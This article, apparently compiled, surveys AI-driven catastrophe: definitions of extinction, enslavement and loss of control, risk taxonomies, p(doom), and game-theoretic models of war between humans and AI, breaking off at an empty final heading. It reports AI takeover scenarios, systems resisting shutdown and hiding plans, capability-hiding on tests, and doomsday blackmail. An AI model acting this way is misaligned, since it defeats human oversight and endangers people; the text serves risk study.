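# AI-driven conflict and its possible outcomes: human extinction, enslavement and lesser catastrophes

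## What extinction, enslavement, loss of control and catastrophe mean

AI-driven conflict is large-scale violent conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) is a party, a weapon or a cause. Writers on catastrophic risk study it mainly for how it could end. They give "existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction" separate meanings, though in ordinary speech the words can sound like degrees of the same danger. Much of the disagreement in this literature depends on which one a writer has in mind.

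Two nuclear-armed states might go to war after handing much of their military planning and weapons production to AI systems. Some months into the war, several of these systems might stop obeying either government. The result could be human extinction, the death of every living human, with some killed in the fighting and the rest in the famine after it. Enslavement would mean that people survive but are ruled by the AI systems, or by a small group that still commands some of them, and have to work for these rulers. In an irreversible collapse, a few million people would survive, but their descendants would never regain the means to rebuild civilisation. If a billion people died, but the survivors switched the systems off and the world recovered within a century, the disaster would usually be called a global catastrophe. Forecasters often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death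 of 10% of humanity within five years, and a billion deaths would be about 12%.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they harm each person). A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Its outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps nearly the same definition but extends the scale of scope to include almost all future generations.

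The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord described the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so thoroughly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. In the other, which Ord called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and enslaves its people.

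Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent enslavement are therefore existential catastrophes on either definition. A billion deaths followed by recovery are not.

Enslavement is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either, whereas permanent enslavement was one of the examples of a terminal outcome. If the people in the imagined war overthrew their rulers after two hundred years, their enslavement would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one, even though some eight generations would have lived and died in it. Bostrom later called a delay of even several million years "brief", so long as humanity ends up on a course to use its resources well. The classification measures an event's effect on humanity's whole future, so it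 is a poor guide to how much the people living through the event suffer. Bostrom said in 2002 that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

Someone living in the tenth year of AI rule could not tell whether an existential catastrophe had happened, since that depends on whether anyone ever escapes. Someone living after a collapse of civilization could not tell either, since that depends on whether people ever rebuild. Bostrom thought one might expect them to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, and concluded that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. The ruined environment Ord describes is one such explanation.

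### Whose extinction

The death of every human is easy to classify under Ord's wording, since the result is a world without humans. It is harder to classify under Bostrom's if an AI system does the killing and survives. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, arguing that there is no reason to think a biological species marks the boundary of what we have reason to value. An AI system that people built might well count as such life. Taken literally, then, Bostrom's wording makes the classification depend also on what the machines did after every human had died.

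Bostrom gives the example of a rich and capable future in which machines have replaced people but lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. This counts as an existential catastrophe because almost all of the value that could have existed never does. A future of conscious machines with good lives would be harder to classify. Bostrom probably did not mean to exclude cases in which such machines kill humanity, though, since he had earlier listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) among the causes of sudden extinction. In his example, someone asks the system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

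Later writers on AI have mostly returned to defining these outcomes in terms of humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows Ord in using the term "humanity", because most of the literature and the leading AI laboratories focus on it. Human extinction in the plain sense means that every human is dead, whatever machines remain and however we judge them. Some forecasting surveys use a looser definition and count humanity as extinct if the world population falls below 5,000.

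Extinction can also be gradual. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) borrows a distinction between direct extinction, in which an event kills everyone, and indirect extinction, in which it leaves the survivors unable to carry on. Nuclear explosions are unlikely to reach everyone on Earth, but uninhabitable land and a shortage of essential resources might kill the survivors over a number of years. Shortly after a nuclear war, an observer could not yet tell whether it would end in extinction, collapse or recovery.

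### Why "existential" is wider than "extinction"

Extinction and existential catastrophe are different concepts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers treating them as the same and rejects the idea. Humanity will go extinct at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and if it had lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision. Counting only premature extinction solves this problem but still leaves out futures in which people survive and lose everything they might have achieved. Bostrom complained that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone, and held that the other failures are comparably serious because they also ruin the prospects of all later generations.

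Scholars have largely accepted the wider usage. Vold and Harris found only one author who reserves "existential risk" for extinction, though they note that two other works call the narrow definition the most common. Some definitions are even wider and include suffering on an astronomical scale.

Bostrom acknowledges that the wider concept has a drawback, which is that applying it can require value judgements. Whether humans are extinct and whether civilisation has stopped short of the technology it could have reached are questions of fact. But whether a technologically advanced world is "dismally" flawed is partly a question of value, and people who agree on every fact about it may still disagree. For example, if AI systems ruled and humans were healthy and comfortable, but no human decision had any effect on the course of events, some people would call this an existential catastrophe and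 others would not.

### Who fights whom

AI-driven conflicts fall into three kinds according to the parties:

- AI against humans: an AI system that has copied itself onto computers in many countries cuts off power and communications to stop people from shutting it down.
- States fighting with AI: two governments send autonomous drones against each other and let software choose the targets, while the aims of the war remain human ones.
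- AI systems against each other: two systems with incompatible goals attack each other's data centres and power stations, and people die because they depend on the same electricity.

A war can change from one kind to another, as the imagined war did when the systems stopped following orders. The kind of conflict also doesn't determine the outcome. States could destroy humanity with weapons they fully control, and an AI system that defeated humans might leave most of them alive.

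Published lists of the dangers tend to cover the first two kinds better than the last. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which humans weaponise powerful AI or lose control of it. Vold and Harris examine three reasons for concern: the difficulty of controlling a very capable system, an arms race, and the use of AI in weapons. They regard only the control problem as new with AI, since nuclear weapons and other technologies also raise the other two. Neither list treats fighting between AI systems as a separate danger. Bostrom's closest remark is that undesirable competition in a large population of machine intelligences could reduce humanity's long-term potential.

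A war can also raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. Ord calls this kind of threat a risk factor, and told Fitch that war between great powers is a good example, since ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the total existential risk. Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh objects that AI might cause one through an accumulation of smaller disruptions, which weaken societies until some shock causes a collapse from which they never recover. On that view, a modest war could be the final shock, but the earlier disruptions would be most of the cause.

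### Misaligned AI, AI takeover and loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from Ord's book, explains how this could happen in reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for some actions and learns to seek more reward. Human values are too complex and subtle for developers to write down as a rule for giving reward, and no known method recovers them fully from people's behaviour, so the system ends up with a flawed copy. The flaw may be harmless in a weak system, but Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent one would have reason to avoid being turned off, because it would earn little reward while off. For similar reasons, it would have reason to gather resources and to hide its plans until people could no longer resist. None of this requires the system to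 feel hatred or fear. The argument assumes that the system plans single-mindedly for reward, and whether advanced AI will do so is disputed.

If such a system succeeded, the result would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, distinguishes this from the case in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else. The two are easy to confuse because life for people without power might be much the same in both. For example, a dictator who used an obedient robot army to force people to work would be enslaving them, but this would not be an AI takeover.

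Bales also separates the claim that AI systems gain power from the claim that humans lose it, and distinguishes three ways humans could lose power. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer secure food and shelter, form social ties or otherwise build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, no humans influence the direction of civilisation, whether as citizens of a democracy or as a single dictator. Enslavement would involve domination and, in most imaginable versions, a good deal of incapacitation. Disenfranchisement could happen to people who are well fed and otherwise free. If irreversible, it is permanent disempowerment, the broad term for humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, with or without violence. Disenfranchisement also matters for survival, because it would take decisions away from people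 who care whether humanity continues to exist. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

"Loss of control" is the loosest of these terms. It means that AI systems are acting outside anyone's control, for any length of time and with any amount of damage. The term covers both a permanent AI takeover and an AI agent that escapes a test environment and runs for two days before an engineer deletes it.

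### What people mean by p(doom)

Much public argument about these outcomes reduces them to one number, "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of disaster from AI. People differ on what counts as disaster. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it as the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that "doom" generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. "X-risk", short for "existential risk", also varies in meaning. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers defines it as extinction by AI only.

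A person's p(doom) can change several-fold depending on what "doom" means. A hypothetical forecaster might give a 4% chance to extinction from AI, 6% to permanent enslavement, 2% to irreversible collapse and 10% to a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, treating these outcomes as mutually exclusive. The forecaster's p(doom) is 4% if doom means extinction, 12% if it means existential catastrophe, and 22% if it means any disaster on the scale of a billion deaths. Two people who both say 12% may therefore expect quite different futures. Axios notes that doom is "in the eye of the beholder", yet it lists an estimate for a "catastrophic outcome" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, beside other people's p(doom) figures as if they were all estimates of the same outcome.

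Careful surveys can also combine different outcomes in one question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses a question from one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which asks for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A single answer covers both, so readers can't tell how much of the probability is for extinction. Benthall (2026) questions a similar phrase in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asking what outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction. Bostrom's answer is any outcome that forecloses the future as thoroughly, but a respondent who doesn't know that theory may have something else in mind, or nothing definite.

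Deadlines can also change when a forecast is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quoted this correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the remedy of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, which is to tie the prediction to something measurable, set a date, and wait. This works poorly for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the prediction. Tetlock's project with others, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, therefore has AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the loss of 10% of the world's population.

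## How risk taxonomies rank these outcomes

Risk taxonomies sort possible disasters into categories. They contain no measurements, so as evidence they are useful only for clarifying how outcomes differ. The main taxonomies use different criteria, such as how much of the future people lose, what started the disaster, how hard it is to stop, and who holds power afterwards. The same event can therefore fall into the worst category of one taxonomy and outside the scope of another.

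A hypothetical case shows how the taxonomies differ. AI systems fight a war against humanity and win. The war kills 40% of all people, about 3.3 billion, and the remaining 5 billion live under the AI systems' rule. Farms, power stations and factories still work. People do the jobs the systems assign them, and no human has any say in how the world is run.

### Sorting by how much of the future people lose

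In 2002, Bostrom published a six-box grid that classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For one person, a car theft is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a local population, the examples are a recession and a genocide. For the whole world, they are the thinning of the ozone layer and an existential risk. Permanent enslavement is also terminal, so enslaving a local population forever belongs in the same box as killing it. Human extinction and the permanent enslavement of all humanity share the worst box, and the grid doesn't rank one above the other.

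The invented war is global in scope. Its intensity depends on whether the survivors' descendants ever regain their freedom. If they do, Bostrom's grid classes a war with 3.3 billion dead as global and endurable, the same category as the thinning of the ozone layer. Bostrom allows that such an event can still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups, but this doesn't change its category. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) writes that a 2008 version of the grid by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković requires an existential risk to be terminal and to span generations. Two centuries of AI rule would span generations but would not be terminal.

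Bostrom also divides existential risks into four groups by how they unfold. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches "posthumanity", a stage far beyond present human abilities. In a "shriek", some posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the things people value are slowly and irrevocably lost. Enslavement has no group of its own. A badly programmed superintelligence that takes over the world is a shriek, and so is a repressive regime founded by the few people who control the first superintelligence. But a world government that halts progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt is a crunch. The classification of these cases depends on the level of technology the world reaches, which has little to do with how the enslaved live. Permanent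 rule by the victorious AI systems would most naturally be a shriek.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in. *What is lock-in?* lays out the full tree, which separates extinction from "failed continuation" and divides the latter into unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopia is undesired, enforced or desired depending on whether none, some or most of the actors living under it want it, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Enslavement by a human tyrant is an enforced dystopia, like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because the tyrant wants it and the slaves don't.

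AI rulers are harder to place. The invented case is an enforced dystopia if they count as actors living in the society they run, but an undesired one if only people count, because no person wants the arrangement. Whether AI rulers count matters little for the main split, since permanent forced labour for all of humanity would be an unrecoverable dystopia either way. It matters more for a milder AI rule under which people were comfortable and most of them approved. That could be a desired dystopia, provided the world had lost most of its value.

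*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by the futurist Alexey Turchin and the risk researcher David Denkenberger, ranks five levels of human safety after the arrival of advanced AI, from worst to best. At the first, at least one person survives, perhaps as a mind copied into a computer. At the second, a group survives and may partly rebuild civilisation, for instance because the AI has halted or left Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger consider both of these levels unacceptable. At the third, the world has avoided an AI catastrophe, for example through a comprehensive ban on AI. At the fourth, civilisation continues much as now with the benefits of AI, and the fifth is a good beyond present imagination. The scale has no level for enslavement. Five billion people working for AI rulers would fit none of the five, since they would be far too numerous and organised for the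 second level and far too unfree for the fourth.

Some authors avoid the problem by narrowing the subject. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, acknowledges that irrecoverable collapse and dystopia are existential risks but uses the term only for scenarios related to extinction. Under that usage, the invented case would not count, however long the AI systems ruled, unless their rule made extinction more likely.

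### Sorting by cause

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen scenarios by the power of the AI and by whose actions cause the harm. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. "Young" AI is slightly above human level, has begun to improve itself and has to fight for its survival. "Mature" AI has already taken over the Earth. The harm may come from human error, terrorists, companies that take reckless risks, AI with the wrong goals, or several parties interacting. A mistaken command to a robot army, for example, is a human error involving narrow AI. The AI's level of power indicates roughly how much time remains to prepare, and the source of the harm indicates where to direct precautions.

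The catalogue has a separate section on wars between AI systems. Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers had neglected these wars because most expected one system to pull far ahead of the rest, while others expected several systems to negotiate and merge. They challenge the first expectation with a rough calculation. If about 100 teams are all within two years of building a self-improving AI, and their finishing dates are evenly spread, each team finishes about a week after the one before, which may be too soon for the first system to have secured a decisive lead. The number of teams and the even spread are guesses, and the result would not hold if a single leading team had a year's advantage. Still, the calculation shows that the expectation of a single dominant AI depends heavily on the gap between competitors.

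Turchin and Denkenberger consider open fighting the most dangerous form of such a war for humans, because side effects such as fallout and nuclear winter could reach the whole planet. People could also become hostages if an AI that was indifferent to humans threatened to release a lethal virus to extort concessions from an AI that cared about them. In another scenario, a young AI builds a doomsday weapon and blackmails humanity directly. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI might do this if it calculated that winning was worth the risk of having to carry out the threat.

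Turchin and Denkenberger describe enslavement as a passing stage. A young AI might need human labour, perhaps only briefly and from only a few slaves, until it had better machines. It might use a virus that infects the brain and permanently damages people's autonomy. Turchin and Denkenberger don't say in that scenario what would happen to the slaves afterwards.

Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue includes a young AI that kills humans for world domination, which fits the cause of the invented war well. The war's outcome is harder to place, because they define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation and expressly set aside wider existential risks. Five billion survivors with working factories meet that definition only if a society run by AI no longer counts as human civilisation. Turchin and Denkenberger don't keep strictly to the definition, though. They include an AI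 that leaves for space and merely stops humans from following, partly because it might cause deaths later, for example by building a structure around the Sun that shaded the Earth.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks almost entirely by how they arise. Its seven dimensions include whether anyone intended the harm, whether humans or AI caused it, and whether one agent or several were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if it threatens something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The invented war passes that threshold hundreds of times over. None of the seven dimensions covers what happens to the survivors. This may not matter much for choosing precautions, because a war started by a terrorist and one started by a faulty command call for different safeguards even if they end the same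 way.

### Sorting by damage and control

The Loss of Control Playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers limited harm that people can easily contain, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and human extinction is the standard example. If an AI system escalated a military conflict until both sides bombed each other, the loss of control would usually be Bounded, because the devastation would eventually stop or stay within some region.

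Stix and colleagues derived these degrees from other people's scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Eight were Bounded and four were Strict. All four Strict scenarios were extinctions, and only one of the 12 was a large war.

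They then plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning the difficulty of interrupting the harm. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold between Deviation and Bounded comes from a US government assessment of national-level threats and scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. If extinction costs $550 trillion and scores 100, the hypothetical war, which leaves 5 billion survivors and costs 40% as much, scores 97.

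A larger difficulty is that the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. As a result, every point lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a disaster that is terrible but short, or one that does modest economic damage but never ends. Permanent AI rule over a productive population might be a disaster of the second kind. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain. Yet they also describe the upper boundary of the Bounded category as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future, and permanent AI rule would cross that boundary even if no one else died.

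In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the state of the world along three separate dimensions: biological survival, the capacity to sustain civilisation, and meaningful human agency, which is people's practical ability to set important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI operates. The corresponding permanent endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. These may overlap, and they reject the idea that the endpoints form a single scale of damage. For example, a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, and the survivors of a disaster with extraordinary mortality might still have a workable route to recovery.

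After the invented war, humans are in no immediate danger of extinction and much of civilisation's capacity remains, but people have lost their agency. This is an existential endpoint if they have no realistic way to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that occur without one. In the second kind, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer reverse the arrangement. The invented case belongs to the first kind because of its 3.3 billion deaths, but if the same AI rule had come about peacefully, it would belong to the second and have the same endpoint.

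### One war in five schemes

The table gives two versions of the invented case, one in which people regain control after two hundred years and civilisation recovers, and one in which they never regain control.

| Scheme | People regain control | People never regain control | Deciding judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's grid | Global and endurable | Global and terminal, therefore existential | Permanence |
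| Ord's split | Not an existential catastrophe | Unrecoverable dystopia | Permanence |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue | Outside the definition of catastrophe | Outside it, unless AI rule counts as the end of civilisation | Deaths, and whether civilisation survives |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Bounded | Beyond Bounded in principle, but disempowerment is out of scope | Economic damage and permanence |
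| Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoints | Catastrophe without an existential endpoint | Permanent disempowerment after a catastrophe | Control, then permanence |

Bostrom's and Ord's classifications depend more on whether humanity recovers than on how many people die. If the war killed 2% of humanity instead of 40%, and AI rule still lasted for ever, their classifications would stay the same. If it killed 99%, but the 83 million survivors were free and eventually rebuilt, both would classify the outcome as less than existential, although more than twice as many people would have died as in the original case.

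The first two rows also stay the same if a human dictator with an obedient robot army replaces the AI rulers. The case no longer falls under the Playbook, because the AI systems are following someone's orders. One person would still be steering civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people before humanity as a whole can be said to have any.

### Judging permanence

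Four of the five schemes rank the second version of the war as worse than the first only because people never recover from it. The two versions are identical on the day the war stops, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a description of the world at one moment can't establish irreversibility. Even if people haven't rebuilt after three centuries, they might still do so later.

The claim that enslavement would be permanent is also very strong. If humans had a constant 1% chance of escaping AI rule each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. AI rule has a substantial chance of lasting indefinitely only if the yearly chance of escape falls quickly towards zero, so an argument for permanence must include a mechanism that would make it fall.

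The taxonomies describe several ways an AI could keep humans from revolting or building a rival. The surveillance and mind control that Bostrom describes would make revolt harder. In Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, a departing AI leaves a guardian behind to stop humans from building a rival, and a brain virus would destroy the autonomy that a revolt requires. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe ways AI rule could end without human effort, such as software faults, conflicts between parts of the system, or rebellious copies of it. They consider such a breakdown improbable at a late stage. It would free humans from AI rule but might also stop whatever the AI was running, including critical infrastructure.

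Given this uncertainty, Greaves considers two ways of defining an existential catastrophe. One is an after-the-fact definition, under which an event qualifies if it actually causes the loss of a large part of the value of humanity's future. The status of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover would then remain uncertain for as long as the regime might still fall, but reducing the chance of a takeover that would probably be permanent would still reduce existential risk. The definition also implies that if helping someone across the road leads, through a chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help itself is an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably strange but doesn't think it is clearly wrong.

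The alternative is to define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. The invented war could then count as an existential catastrophe in its first year if the evidence at the time made permanent AI rule very likely, and it would still count as one if people unexpectedly escaped sixty years later. This lets decision-makers use the category while they can still affect the outcome. However, two observers who agree about all the deaths and destruction may classify the war differently because they disagree about the chances of escape.

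A third option is to drop the requirement of permanence. *What is lock-in?* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill defines lock-in as a value system taking control of some or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. A ten-thousand-year regime would presumably qualify even if it eventually fell. A forecast of ten thousand years can't be checked in advance any more than a forecast of eternity can, but stating a length at least makes the forecast more definite.

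Extinction mostly avoids this problem because it is permanent once the last human is dead. Stix and colleagues suspect that extinction is over-represented among their 12 concrete scenarios because its harm is so easy to calculate. Enslavement is at the other extreme, since nobody can observe in advance whether it will end. Its beginning may also be unobservable, as Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost.

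### From categories to probabilities

The Playbook has eight Bounded scenarios and four Strict ones, but this doesn't mean that Bounded outcomes are twice as likely. The counts reflect which scenarios authors chose to write about and described in enough detail to price. The length of Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue is no better a guide to likelihood, because dividing one scenario into three adds two entries without increasing the danger. They reasonably take the number of scenarios as a sign that no single precaution will be enough, and leave the relative probabilities to later work.

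Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension added to the grid, with values that come from outside it. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from any cause below 25%, and considered crunches much less likely than bangs. He acknowledged that these were subjective opinions. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% could use the same grid.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but they do show which probabilities an estimate would need:

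P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once an AI-mediated catastrophe has happened. As an illustration, if the chance of such a catastrophe is 20% and Q is 90%, the chance of reaching one of the endpoints through a catastrophe is 2%. If the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe is 3%, the total is 5%. A forecaster who considered only wars would miss that 3%, which is more than half of the total.

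Forecasters also can't find Q by estimating the endpoints separately and multiplying. If survivors of a war have an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment, their chance of avoiding both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 80% if collapse and disempowerment always occur together and 60% if they never do. Multiplying gives 64%, which is right only if the two are independent. They probably aren't, because a society that can't rebuild its industry is poorly placed to resist AI rulers. A convincing argument that AI could start a devastating war helps forecasters estimate the first term of the formula, but they still have to estimate Q.

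## Game-theoretic models of war between humans and AI

War destroys things both sides want, so two sides that can foresee the result have a reason to agree on it without fighting. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers explanations of why they sometimes fail to agree. Political scientists and economists developed game-theoretic models for wars between states, and several authors have recently applied them to AI. The models help in assessing the first term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the chance that a catastrophe happens. They treat an AI system as a player with goals, which requires only that it behave as if it had them.

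### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon models two sides that must divide something they both want. They can agree on shares or fight. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

Suppose humans and an AI system have to divide 100 units of resources, such as land, energy and computing power. If they fought, the winner would take everything, humans would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 units from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to humans and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the AI. Humans should refuse any share below 50, and the AI should refuse any share below 30, which leaves at most 70 for humans. Both sides therefore do better than war if humans get between 50 and 70, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the total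 that the two sides would lose from the fighting.

Changing the odds moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. If humans would win with probability 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. A stronger side can get more without fighting. The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the stakes finely or make up the difference with other payments. Fearon thinks most disputes between states meet both conditions.

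An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to agree on a deal that both prefer to war, not just that their goals conflict or that each might gain from winning. Fearon finds two reasons convincing: the sides have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI believes it would win with probability 0.7, while humans still put their own chance at 0.6. The AI now values war at 60, so it will leave humans at most 40. Humans still insist on at least 50, so no peaceful division is acceptable to both sides. Slight overconfidence doesn't rule out peace. If the AI put its chance at 0.5, it would leave humans up to 60, and both sides would accept any human share between 50 and 60. The bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

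Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so he asks why they don't share what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) generalize this problem. When each side's strength is private information, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will fight unless it gets a large share, and a weak side will claim to be strong unless the claim carries some risk of war.

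In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war. There has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and weapons that work on people may not work on software. Researchers also understand little about how an AI system forms its plans.

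Goldstein recognises that this doesn't show the two sides would disagree, since victory might be equally hard for both to predict. He therefore adds that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that humans may assume AI will never be more than a docile servant. In the worked example, humans who were certain of victory would demand at least 90, but the AI would leave them no more than 70. Both claims are plausible, but they go beyond Fearon's strict theory, in which sides with the same information don't disagree. This part of Goldstein's case depends on errors of judgement, although he otherwise assumes that both sides act more or less rationally.

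An AI might also gain by appearing weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) includes a model in which humans test AI systems and would halt any they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare, lose little by hiding their ability, and are likely to succeed, all of them hide it, including well-aligned systems, which would also lose by being halted. Humans can then infer little about a system's capability from a low test score, and nothing about whether it is misaligned from catching it hiding.

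### Power shifts

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning can still end up fighting. Suppose humans and an AI both know that humans would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but that this will fall to 0.2 next year as the AI improves. They must divide 100 units once and for all, either by fighting now or by bargaining next year, and each side loses 10 units if they fight. Fighting now is worth 50 units to humans. Next year, war would be worth 70 to the AI, so humans could get at most 30 from a bargain and would do better to attack now.

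This is a bad result for the AI too, because it expects only 30 from war this year. It would gladly promise humans 55 next year and keep 45. But by then war will be worth only 10 to humans, and the AI could cut its offer to 30 or less without provoking a war. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

Whether the sides fight depends on the size of the shift. If the human chance of victory fell only to 0.5, next year's best bargain would give humans 60, and they would have no need to fight this year. It also depends on what the sides are dividing. Fearon points out that a rising power can offer concessions while it is still weak. Suppose there were a new pot of 100 in each of two years, and the winner of a war this year kept both. War now would be worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to humans. The AI could instead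 give them 90 this year and 30 next year, a total of 120, and keep 80 for itself, more than the 70 it expects from fighting.

With ten yearly pots, no such offer would be enough. War now would be worth 590 to humans, but this year's entire pot plus the best bargain over the other nine would give them only 290. The argument for preventive war is therefore strongest when the shift is large and fast and its effects last long.

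Goldstein expects AI to cause shifts in power like this. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. The sudden gains are probably the most dangerous, since a gradual shift allows a series of smaller bargains. Some bargains would themselves shift power, which makes compromise on them unusually difficult. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans if they allowed the AI to improve itself.

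A further commitment problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose humans would win with probability 0.75 if they attacked first, but only 0.45 if the AI did. Humans would then need at least 65 to hold back, and the AI would leave them no more than 55. Baliga and Sjöström show that suspicion can be enough to start such a war. In one of their models, almost no player would prefer war to a secure peace, but every player attacks because each fears that the other may be one of the few who would.

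### Missing focal points and total war

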